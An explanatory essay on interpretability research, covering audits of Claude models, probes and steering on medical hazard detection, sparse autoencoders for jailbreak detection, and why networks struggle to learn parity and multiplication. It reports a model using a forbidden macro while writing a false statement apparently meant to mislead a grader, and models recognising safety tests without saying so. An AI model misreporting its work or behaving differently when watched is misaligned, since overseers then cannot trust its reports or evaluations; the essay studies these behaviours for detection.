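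After behavioural tests found the fault, the researchers looked inside the model and found active features for deception, which suggested that it might be lying on purpose. They then made an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the final answer. The graph showed that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's. The deception features became active only after the model had answered. Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive but did register the discrepancy afterwards.

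Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English messages in another language. One replied in Russian to a late-night message about drinking vodka. Again, the behaviour was noticed before the model was interpreted, since anyone reading the answer would see it. The researchers' tools showed that the model represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it still answered in Russian when they changed the drink to champagne.

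This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Bob, in Casper's parable, also looked at the training data, but the researchers had a hint from inside the model about what to look for. A search for English prompts with foreign-language answers would also have found the examples, if someone had thought of it.

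Interpretation revealed more on its own when the researchers used it to check whether Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in normal use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random points in each conversation and checked whether any description of the activations there mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs of such awareness in more than 5% of conversations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

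Reading the output would therefore have missed most of this. Nobody can check what the model really "believed", so the researchers tested whether their measure moved in the expected direction. The measure fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the activations towards or away from awareness of testing. They grant that asking the model afterwards might work as well, though the model might then work out the answer afresh or answer dishonestly. The measure also missed some awareness. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned being tested more often than the 50 samples revealed.

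A planted version of the problem would provide a known answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes this approach. It asks an activation oracle directly whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then repeats the question with the two options reversed in case the oracle is biased towards the option listed last.

The clearest example of a hidden motive comes from the pre-release audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, documented in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small stored routines. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions of its activations characterized the line as a way to mislead a grader. Searching the script for macros would have revealed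 the broken rule and the false statement, but not the motive, because the model wrote nothing about a grader.

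## A language model that encodes medical hazards but does not report them

A model's activations can contain information that does not appear in its written answers, such as the signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a safety test. If that information could have corrected a wrong answer, researchers might hope to fix the answer by making the model use it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on medical messages in *Interpretability without actionability* and mostly failed.

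Researchers asked language models whether each of 400 messages and notes about patients contained a hazard that needed action. A doctor wrote half of them, and the rest were real messages from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three doctors judged that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide. The main model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1%) in its written answers. It also raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

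The researchers then trained a probe at each of the model's 28 layers. Each probe estimates

$$P(\text{hazard}\mid\mathbf{h})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$$

where **h** is the activity at that layer, averaged over the words of the message, **w** and *b* come from training, and σ turns any number into a probability. The probes learned from four fifths of the cases at a time and made predictions for the remaining fifth. The best one, at layer 23, had an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1% from 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

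### Attempts at correction

The researchers tried one method on a second model, Steerling-8B, which scores 33,732 medical concepts while producing its answer and lets a user overwrite the scores. For each case, they overwrote the scores of 20 concepts linked to the kind of hazard in that case.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They fixed the top 20 at the activation levels typical of hazards that the model had detected.

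The other two methods are nearly the same as each other. Both push the activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{detected}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{missed}}}{\|\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{detected}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{missed}}\|}$$

Here α is the strength of the push. One method applies it at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

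| Change | Missed hazards now detected | Detected hazards now missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set high | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
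| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random push, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random push, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only the cases the doctor wrote. Overwriting random concepts fixed more errors than overwriting the relevant ones, so the concepts' meaning seems to have made no difference. The strongest push at layer 23 did best and raised detected hazards from 65 to 80.

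Even that result may overstate how well the push works, because the researchers calculated it from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. The counts also leave out the harmless cases, so by these counts a model that answered "call 911" to everything would fix all 79 errors and introduce no new ones.

It is hard to tell why editing the autoencoder's features had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the edit may have been too weak to affect the text, since editing random features and doubling the levels changed nothing either. The autoencoder was also trained on only 62,662 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had 1,455 features active at a time, which is hardly sparse. Trying an edit already known to work would have shown whether the set-up could detect an effect.

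### What the 53 points measure

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, while the detection rate also depends on the threshold above which a case counts as a hazard. Suppose a probe gives four hazards the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and five harmless cases the scores 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The hazard scores higher in 19 of the 20 pairs of one hazard and one harmless case, so the probe's AUC is 0.95.

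| Threshold | Hazards detected | False alarms | AUC minus detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 70 points |
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 45 points |
| 0.35 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 20 points |
| 0.15 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 | −5 points |

The scores are the same in every row, so the "gap" can't measure unused knowledge, and a cautious threshold is enough to produce it.

A fairer comparison uses the probe's own decisions. At layer 23 it classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, making 15 mistakes. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it detected 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. Its detection rate was therefore at least 44 percentage points higher than that of the written answers.

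Part of that difference comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A program searched them for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor", so advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider" counted as a miss. The hazards also included 21 privacy problems, for which a good answer might not mention a doctor. With a more careful program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, leaving a difference of at least 17 points from the probe.

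About half of the 79 hazards that the scoring program counted as missed therefore seem not to have been missed. Basu and colleagues argue that the program doesn't bias the comparison because it treats steered and unsteered answers alike. But some of the 19 corrections may only have changed the wording of answers that were already adequate.

### What the probe may have read

The probe learned from about 320 cases that doctors had labelled, whereas Qwen received only an instruction. The probe could therefore have learned any regularity that separates the two groups, including a shortcut. One was available, because 132 of the doctor's 200 cases were hazards, compared with 12 of the 200 real messages. A probe that recognised only which half a case came from would have an AUC of

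$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144}+\frac{188}{256}\right)\approx 0.83$$

The probe at the first layer already had an AUC of 0.96, and the next 23 layers raised it by only about 0.02. Averaged activity at the first layer is probably little more than a summary of the words in the message, so much of the result may just show that hazardous messages contain telltale words. Scoring the doctor's cases separately and comparing the probe with a simple word-counting classifier would help settle this.

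One standard control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If the probe still scores well, its original score isn't evidence that the activations contain the information. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted people's ratings of words from the language model BERT's representations of them. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.74, and it was still 0.30 after the researchers shuffled the ratings. Shuffling wouldn't expose the shortcut in the hazard data, though, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the source of each message.

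Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by erasing it from the activations and checking whether the answers get worse. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. Liu looked at wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least six of ten attempts. A probe distinguished these from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, only a little better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind.

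Erasing the corresponding direction lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing ten random directions made almost no difference. The model was therefore using something in that direction, but none of 29 ways of steering the activations improved its accuracy on 1,273 questions. Liu checked that the same code could change how often the model refused requests, so this failure is more informative than the null results for Basu's autoencoder.

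Liu suggests that the direction is entangled with the reasoning the model needs, since 88% of it overlaps with the general difference between right and wrong answers. A much simpler remedy, taking the most common of ten answers, raised accuracy by 7.4 points on held-out questions.

### Directions that detect and directions that change

A direction that separates two kinds of case may not be the one that changes the model's behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about places and things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe perfectly distinguished these questions from questions about real places and things, but the model often invented an answer anyway.

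The researchers compared directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions that detected invented names had cosines of 0.12 and −0.06 with the direction that makes the model refuse to answer. With a cosine of 0.12, a push of 10 units along one direction moves the activations only 1.2 units along the other. Adding the second detecting direction even made the model invent more answers.

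Turning the first direction by 15 degrees towards refusal worked better. The model then refused 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of questions about more plausible ones, and wrongly refused 1.8% of real questions. One direction both detected and controlled a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in formatting marks.

Galeone and colleagues hoped the angle might predict which behaviours can be steered, but found that it doesn't. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports no general rule. For deception and awareness of high stakes, the method that found the best directions for detection was not the one that found the best directions for steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy. A developer who has found a direction therefore still has to test whether it steers the model.

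### Repairs that worked

Correcting wrong concepts did make the concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built it to grade osteoarthritis on a four-level scale, using a collection of 36,369 X-rays:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}=g(\mathbf{x}),\qquad \hat{y}=f(\hat{\mathbf{c}})$$

Here *g* and *f* are the model's two parts, **x** is the X-ray, **ĉ** is the list of predicted concepts, such as bone spurs, and *ŷ* is the grade.

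Correcting a concept in the knee model has to affect the grade, because the model calculates the grade from the concepts alone. Steerling seems not to rely on its concepts alone, since 99.92% of its concept scores were below 0.01 and the relevant ones hardly differed between detected and missed hazards. The knee model also received new information about each X-ray, whereas the pushes to Qwen were the same for every message. However, somebody must check the concepts for each X-ray, and correcting them doesn't stop the model from making the same mistake on the next patient, as editing the asthma term in an additive model does.

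Sieve, a 2024 project by Tilde Research, used sparse autoencoder features to repair a fault that a company had met in practice. The company used a language model to write software tests and wanted them to avoid regular expressions, a notation for matching patterns in text. The model kept using them. Better prompts made it break other instructions, and having a second model rewrite the tests hadn't worked either. Sieve detects the features for regular expressions and shifts the activations away from them. (Lee and colleagues describe it the wrong way round, as promoting regular expressions.)

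Sam Marks, who worked on the audit of the model that tailored its answers to its grader, said that Sieve is the first known use of such features on a problem that arose in practice, if the results hold up. The features beat directions from supervised probes, but Marks saw about a 30% chance that this was due to bad luck with the probes' training data. Readers also pointed out that a program can easily detect regular expressions in the output and have the model rewrite that part, which Sieve's developers hadn't tried.

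### Features on other kinds of text

An autoencoder's features depend on the text used to train it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same small chat model, one using 400 million tokens of web text and the other using 400 million tokens of conversations. They then tried to rebuild the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls whether the model refuses.

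One feature from the conversation autoencoder approximated this direction better than 32 features from the web autoencoder. Removing that feature also stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the direction itself. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can miss a concept that is rare in its training data, though Lee and colleagues describe the feature as failing to carry over from chat to web text.

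In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included "jailbreaks", text designed to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers had expected a probe that used only a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less able to learn shortcuts.

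The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder, so the autoencoder must have discarded some of the relevant information.

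The features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which also kept the ordinary probes from learning them. The team still considers autoencoders useful for this kind of debugging, but decided to give research on them a lower priority.

Marks replied that the experiment doesn't test whether autoencoders find the right concepts, because even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a better classifier. A rule based on a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team answered that people care about the concept of harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find it. Another reader suggested that a model might have its own, slightly different concept of harm. A feature for that concept would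 match people's labels less well but might predict the model's behaviour better.

The interpretability company Goodfire objects that such comparisons mostly use clean labels and data similar to the training data. This objection applies less to DeepMind's test, which deliberately used new jailbreaks.

Later results are mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. But in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that autoencoders can steer models better than simple methods do, contrary to an influential earlier comparison.

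### Locating an error and correcting it

Locating an error can mean finding the information that would have prevented it. To correct the error from inside the model, researchers also need a change that the rest of the model responds to, that helps on the cases the model gets wrong, and that doesn't affect the cases it gets right. The probe on Qwen doesn't show that a change would do any of these things. Basu and colleagues suggest retraining the model, which could change how it uses the information, but they didn't test this.

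They also suggest using the probe as an alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. For this, the probe only has to predict reliably, even if Qwen doesn't use the same information. A classifier trained on the text of the same 400 messages might work just as well, in which case the alarm wouldn't need Qwen.

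## Parity, a function that gradient descent fails to learn

Steering and editing can at best bring out something that a model has already learned, and models never learn some tasks. The standard example is parity, where the task is to say whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits in a string of ones and zeros is odd. If the second, third and fifth bits count, the string 01101 has three ones in those places, so the answer is "odd". The learner sees random strings with their correct answers and has to work out which bits count.

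A network that fails to learn parity scores about 50%, the same as guessing. As in other cases where a network fails to learn, the score doesn't show whether the network can't represent the function, the examples don't determine it, training can't find it, or training hasn't found it yet. Parity is simple enough for researchers to tell these explanations apart.

### A small network that computes parity

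Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, show that one hidden layer is enough to represent any parity. Let *s* be the number of ones among the bits that count. Each hidden unit subtracts a constant from *s* and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU. Three units together can detect one even number, such as 4:

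$$\text{ReLU}(s-3.5)-2\,\text{ReLU}(s-4)+\text{ReLU}(s-4.5)$$

This equals 0.5 when *s* is 4 and 0 when *s* is any other whole number. For example, when *s* is 5 it equals 1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 0. With three units for each even number, the total is 0.5 if *s* is even and 0 if it is odd. There are 16 even numbers from 0 to 30, so 48 hidden units can compute any parity of 30 bits.

The examples also determine the answer. There are 2³⁰ possible subsets of 30 bits, or about 1.1 billion, and a wrong subset gives the right answer to a random example half the time. After 40 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is about 0.001. Nobody has to try them all, either. Each example is a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that solving these equations takes only polynomial time. (This requires correct labels. If even a small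 share are wrong, the problem becomes much harder.)

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with ten hidden units per bit, far more than necessary. Accuracy got worse as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits it no longer rose above chance in any reasonable time.

### How little the gradient reveals

Gradient descent learns about the task only through the gradient, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked how much the gradient would change if different bits counted. Let *p* be the network's output, **w** its weights, and *h* the true parity, written as +1 for even and −1 for odd. With the squared loss ½(*p* − *h*)², averaged over all inputs, the gradient is

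$$\nabla F_h(\mathbf{w})=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_{\mathbf{w}}(x)\,\mathbf{g}(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x)\,\mathbf{g}(x)\big],\qquad \mathbf{g}(x)=\frac{\partial p_{\mathbf{w}}(x)}{\partial \mathbf{w}}$$

The first term is the same for every parity, so only the second depends on the target. For each weight, the second term measures how strongly the effect of changing that weight correlates with *h* across inputs.

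Any two different parities are uncorrelated. Some bit counts for one and not for the other, and flipping it changes only one of the two answers, so they agree on exactly half of all inputs. Mathematically, uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions. A vector's squared components along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than its squared length, and the same holds here for each component *g*ⱼ of **g**:

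$$\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,g_j(x)]\big)^2\le \mathbb{E}_x\big[g_j(x)^2\big]$$

Here 𝓗 is the set of possible parities. Adding up over all the weights and dividing by the number of parities gives the result:

$$\text{Var}_h\big[\nabla F_h(\mathbf{w})\big]\le\frac{G(\mathbf{w})^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

where *G*² is an upper limit on the average squared length of **g**.

For 30 bits, the variance is at most *G*² divided by 1,073,741,824, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than *G*/32,768. The network's responses can correlate strongly with a few parities or faintly with many, but not strongly with a billion at once. The gradient therefore points in nearly the same direction for almost every choice of hidden bits. Estimating the gradient from *n* examples also adds noise of roughly *G*/√*n*, so each step would need about a billion examples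 to reduce the noise to the size of the part that depends on the target. A larger network would help only if it made *G* enormous.

The theorem assumes a differentiable model and uncorrelated targets whose average square is at most 1. The loss must be the squared loss or, for targets of +1 and −1, a classification loss that doesn't change too steeply. The theorem covers the gradient at one setting of the weights, averaged over all inputs, so it doesn't by itself prove that a whole training run fails. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual inputs. According to Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, later work extends the impossibility result to training on small batches, but only under limits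 on batch size and gradient precision.

Furman and colleagues also studied what slows training in tree tensor networks, simplified models that combine their inputs along a tree and can represent parity. Training slows where the loss is almost flat. Near a half-learned parity of *n* bits, moving a small distance ε lowers the loss by at most an amount on the order of ε to the power *n*/2. For 30 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is about 10⁻¹⁵. They also proved that if the model can represent the target exactly, any local minimum (a point where every small change makes the loss worse) with the smallest possible weights has the lowest possible loss.

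### Why transformers avoid sensitive functions

The bound on the gradient matters only when the target could be any of many parities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a parity fixed in advance isn't hard for a suitable network to learn. But transformers, the networks behind most language models, have trouble learning even a fixed parity, such as the parity of all the bits. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this to the function's sensitivity.

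The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function *f* is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length *n*:

$$as_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x \#\{i: f(x^{\oplus i})\neq f(x)\}$$

where *x*<sup>⊕i</sup> is the string *x* with bit *i* flipped. For three bits, the parity of the whole string has a sensitivity of 3, because every flip changes the answer. A majority vote has a sensitivity of 1.5: no single flip matters for 000 and 111, and two of the three do for each of the other six strings. In longer strings, majority's sensitivity grows only like √*n*, while parity's is always *n*.

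A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, and in a long string one bit usually changes an average very little. Flipping any bit reverses the parity, so the network has to amplify these tiny differences. Layer normalisation can do this, because it divides activations by their spread and so magnifies them when the spread is small. But this works only if the weights are almost exactly right.

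Hahn and Rofin's theorem measures how fragile the result is. Let *S* be the average squared change in the output when every input string has length *n* and the weights move a distance ρ in a random direction. For a transformer *T* with *K* layers, width *d* and outputs of +1 or −1,

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty} S_{\rho,n}(T)\ \ge\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n(T)}{n}-K e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

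The last term is negligible for a wide network, so for parity the right-hand side is close to 1. This is the squared error of a model that always answers 0, halfway between parity's two possible outputs. If the strings are long enough, even a tiny change to the weights ruins the solution. Gradient descent tends to find solutions that tolerate small changes, so it is more likely to learn less sensitive functions.

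This bias doesn't make parity impossible to learn. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to compute it on strings of up to 30 bits, although they discarded the runs that failed. The solutions became more fragile as the strings got longer, whereas those for majority were far more robust and changed little with length. The theorem applies to encoders (transformers in which every position can draw on every other) whose width is more than 12 times their number of layers. It assumes that the weights stay bounded as the strings get longer, and it describes the solutions rather than the training that leads to them.

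The bias also affects how transformers fill gaps in their training data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Over all 1,024 strings, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones. A developer might therefore expect errors where a small change to the input should change the answer.

### Progress while the loss stays flat

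Training can appear to be failing even when it is working. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied parities that depend on only a few bits. If three out of 50 bits matter, there are only 19,600 possible subsets, so the bound allows a signal of up to *G*/140. They trained many kinds of network on strings of 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. With a suitable learning rate, each of the 15 main designs learned the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs.

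In most of the designs, the loss barely moved for a long time and then fell suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded almost at once, as some would have if training were a random search, even though the sudden drop looks like such a search getting lucky.

Suppose a single ReLU unit adds up five bits, written as +1 or −1, with every weight equal to 1, and the correct answer is the parity of two of those bits. If training rewards the unit's output for correlating with the answer, the first step of gradient descent raises the weights on the two relevant bits by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three weights by 1/16. One such unit can't compute the parity, but its gradient is already different for the relevant bits than for the others. This difference shrinks quickly as the number of relevant bits grows.

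In larger networks, Barak and colleagues tracked how far the most-changed weight moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily while the loss was flat, and it changed in a clearly different way when they trained on random answers. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all the others.

Inspection can therefore distinguish a network that is learning slowly from one that isn't learning, at least in this problem. Computing the measure doesn't require knowing which bits matter, but interpreting it requires a comparison with training on noise. Barak and colleagues didn't work out how to use it to predict when the loss would fall. A developer who already suspected a parity of three bits could also test all 19,600 three-bit subsets without training a network.

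They proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns such parities if the number of relevant bits, *k*, is even and the length, *n*, is odd and much larger than *k*. The proof also assumes special starting weights and batches of somewhat more than *n*ᵏ examples. In their experiments, training often succeeded with ordinary starting weights and even with one example at a time.

### Learning parity in steps

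Parity is much easier to learn when the training data include intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) split a parity of 32 bits into 16 parities of two bits each, then combined the results in pairs until one remained. The strings had 64 bits, so there were about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets of 32 bits but only 2,016 possible pairs. The bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allows a gradient signal of up to about *G*/45 for a pair, but only about *G*/1,400,000,000 for the whole parity.

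The experiments used one-layer transformers trained on 100,000 of these strings. A model trained only on final answers did no better than guessing. A model solved the task when, during training, it received the correct result of each step before going on to the next. When a model had to build on its own results instead, early mistakes caused errors in later steps, and it succeeded only with an extra mechanism that blocked the output of steps it hadn't yet learned.

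Their theorems match this. A single update of the weights is enough to learn the parity if the correct steps are supplied and the number of examples grows slightly faster than the square of the string's length. Without any steps, no method that relies on approximate gradients can learn the parity within a certain polynomial number of updates. This negative result assumes that the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the length, that the small errors in the gradients may be the worst possible ones, and that the model processes each example separately. The positive result is for a simplified transformer with a built-in function that computes the parity of two bits, so training only has to find which two bits to combine.

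The steps also have to come from someone who already knows which bits the parity depends on, so they don't help anyone discover an unknown parity. This matters less for tasks such as multiplication, where people know the steps.

To find the parity of a whole string in steps, a model can keep a running total. Each new result depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays low however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that solutions that used these steps remained robust at about 300 bits. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve this task with steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives an upper limit on the error on new strings. This limit grows in proportion to the string's length with steps and exponentially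 without them. The derivation assumes an idealised learner that finds solutions with small weights and little fragility.

Presenting the steps in a consistent order also helps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports experiments on strings of 100 bits. When every example used the same order of steps, the number of examples needed hardly depended on how many of the bits affected the parity. When the order varied at random, the number of examples needed grew almost in proportion to the number of those bits.

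A network trained with intermediate steps can later learn to work without them. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with all the steps and removed them in four stages. Their four-layer transformer then computed a parity of 16 out of 30 bits directly, with 100% accuracy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen no progress at about this length, so whether a task is learnable can depend on the training procedure. The trained model's attention weights showed that each layer combined the correct pairs. Huang and colleagues had designed the connections between layers to fit the tree of steps, which made this easier, and their proof relies on that design.

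Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. They also trained transformers to keep a running count that resets to zero at a fixed number, a task whose simplest case is parity. But as they removed more of the written-out steps, the models became less accurate on strings drawn from a different distribution. A model that learns to give the answer directly can therefore be less reliable than it was when it wrote out the steps.

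## Four-digit multiplication in small transformers

Multiplication, like parity, has a simple method that small networks often fail to learn from examples. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer without writing out any steps. A model trained in the standard way, on questions and answers alone, got under 1% of the products right. Another model of the same size also saw intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed during training, and it got all 1,000 test products right. Having a model that succeeded made it easier for the researchers to study why the other failed.

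Both models had two layers with four attention heads each and were trained on the same 80,800 problems. A larger model with 12 layers and eight heads, trained in the standard way, still got under 1% of answers right. The failed two-layer model got about 81% of individual digits right, so a developer who scored digits instead of whole answers might have thought it was nearly competent.

### Digit sums and carries

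Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units digits and *c*₀ is the units digit of the answer. In long multiplication, the product of *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ belongs at position *i* + *j*. The digit sum for position *k* is therefore

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j$$

Adding the carry *r* from the previous position gives a running sum, which determines both the answer digit and the next carry:

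$$\hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\left\lfloor\frac{\hat c_k}{10}\right\rfloor$$

Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit of the running sum, and the half-brackets drop it. For 12 × 34:

| Position | Digit sum | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
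| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the answer is 408.

With four-digit factors, the digit sum for position 3 contains four products, and the carry into it depends on six more. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency because the model has to combine information from many places in the question. The running sum makes the task manageable because it contains all the information from earlier positions that is needed to compute the later digits.

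The intermediate steps for 12 × 34 are 48 + 360, followed by the total so far, 408. During training, the researchers deleted eight tokens from the start of the steps after each pass through the data, until only questions and answers remained. Huang and colleagues removed steps in a similar way for parity. All the numbers had their units digit first, so the models wrote the answer in the order that carries move.

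### How the successful model multiplies

The successful model uses some positions in the text as storage. In its first layer, each attention head attends mostly to one digit from each factor and stores information about that pair in the activations at the current position. When the model later writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the information about the pairs that digit depends on.

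For example, *c*₂ depends on *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁, *a*₀*b*₂ and the running sum from position 1. The model stores *a*₂*b*₀ at the position of *b*₀, and *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂ at the position of *b*₂. It stores *a*₁*b*₀ and *a*₀*b*₁, which it needs for the running sum, at the position of *c*₀. It's less clear where it gets *a*₀*b*₀, but that product has little effect on *c*₂.

Attention patterns show where a model gets information but not how the model uses it, so Bai and colleagues ran two more tests. First, they changed one digit of the question at a time and measured the effect on the score for each answer digit. In the successful model, the middle answer digits responded to all the question digits they should depend on, but in the failed model some of these effects were missing. Second, they trained probes to read the running sum from the second layer, and the probes' errors were much smaller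 in the successful model.

A head that draws on two digits adds their representations together. If a share α of its attention goes to *a*ᵢ and the rest to *b*ⱼ, its output is roughly

$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j$$

where *A*ᵢ and *B*ⱼ are the head's representations of the two digits. This is a sum and not a product, but it can identify the pair, and later parts of the network can then work out the product. If α is one half, the pair 3 and 4 gives the same output as 4 and 3, which does no harm because the products are equal. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums a Minkowski sum. In a plot, it can appear as ten clusters, one for each value of one digit, with each cluster arranged like a small copy of the whole.

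The model represents single digits with waves, or Fourier components. Bai and colleagues fitted its final activations for each digit *n* with six terms:

$$1,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10},\quad \cos\frac{2\pi n}{5},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{5},\quad (-1)^n$$

The fit typically explained 99% of the variation across the ten digits. Six terms would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers, so this is much better than chance. The last term separates even digits from odd ones. The two terms with a 5 in the denominator place the digits around a circle in steps of 72 degrees, so that *n* and *n* + 5 have the same angle. Together, these three terms put the digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism:

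| Angle | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even pentagon | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Odd pentagon | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

The failed model's activations showed no obvious pattern. Bai and colleagues didn't disturb the prism to test whether the successful model depends on it, so the prism may be a by-product of learning to multiply.

### Why the middle digits fail

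The failed model learned *c*₀, *c*₁ and *c*₇ almost immediately and *c*₂ some time later, but never learned *c*₃ to *c*₆. Once the outer digits were right, the middle ones produced all the remaining loss and therefore all the gradient, but their losses stopped falling. The 12-layer model showed a similar pattern. Bai and colleagues conclude that training got stuck in a local optimum before the model built the connections it needed to collect the running sum.

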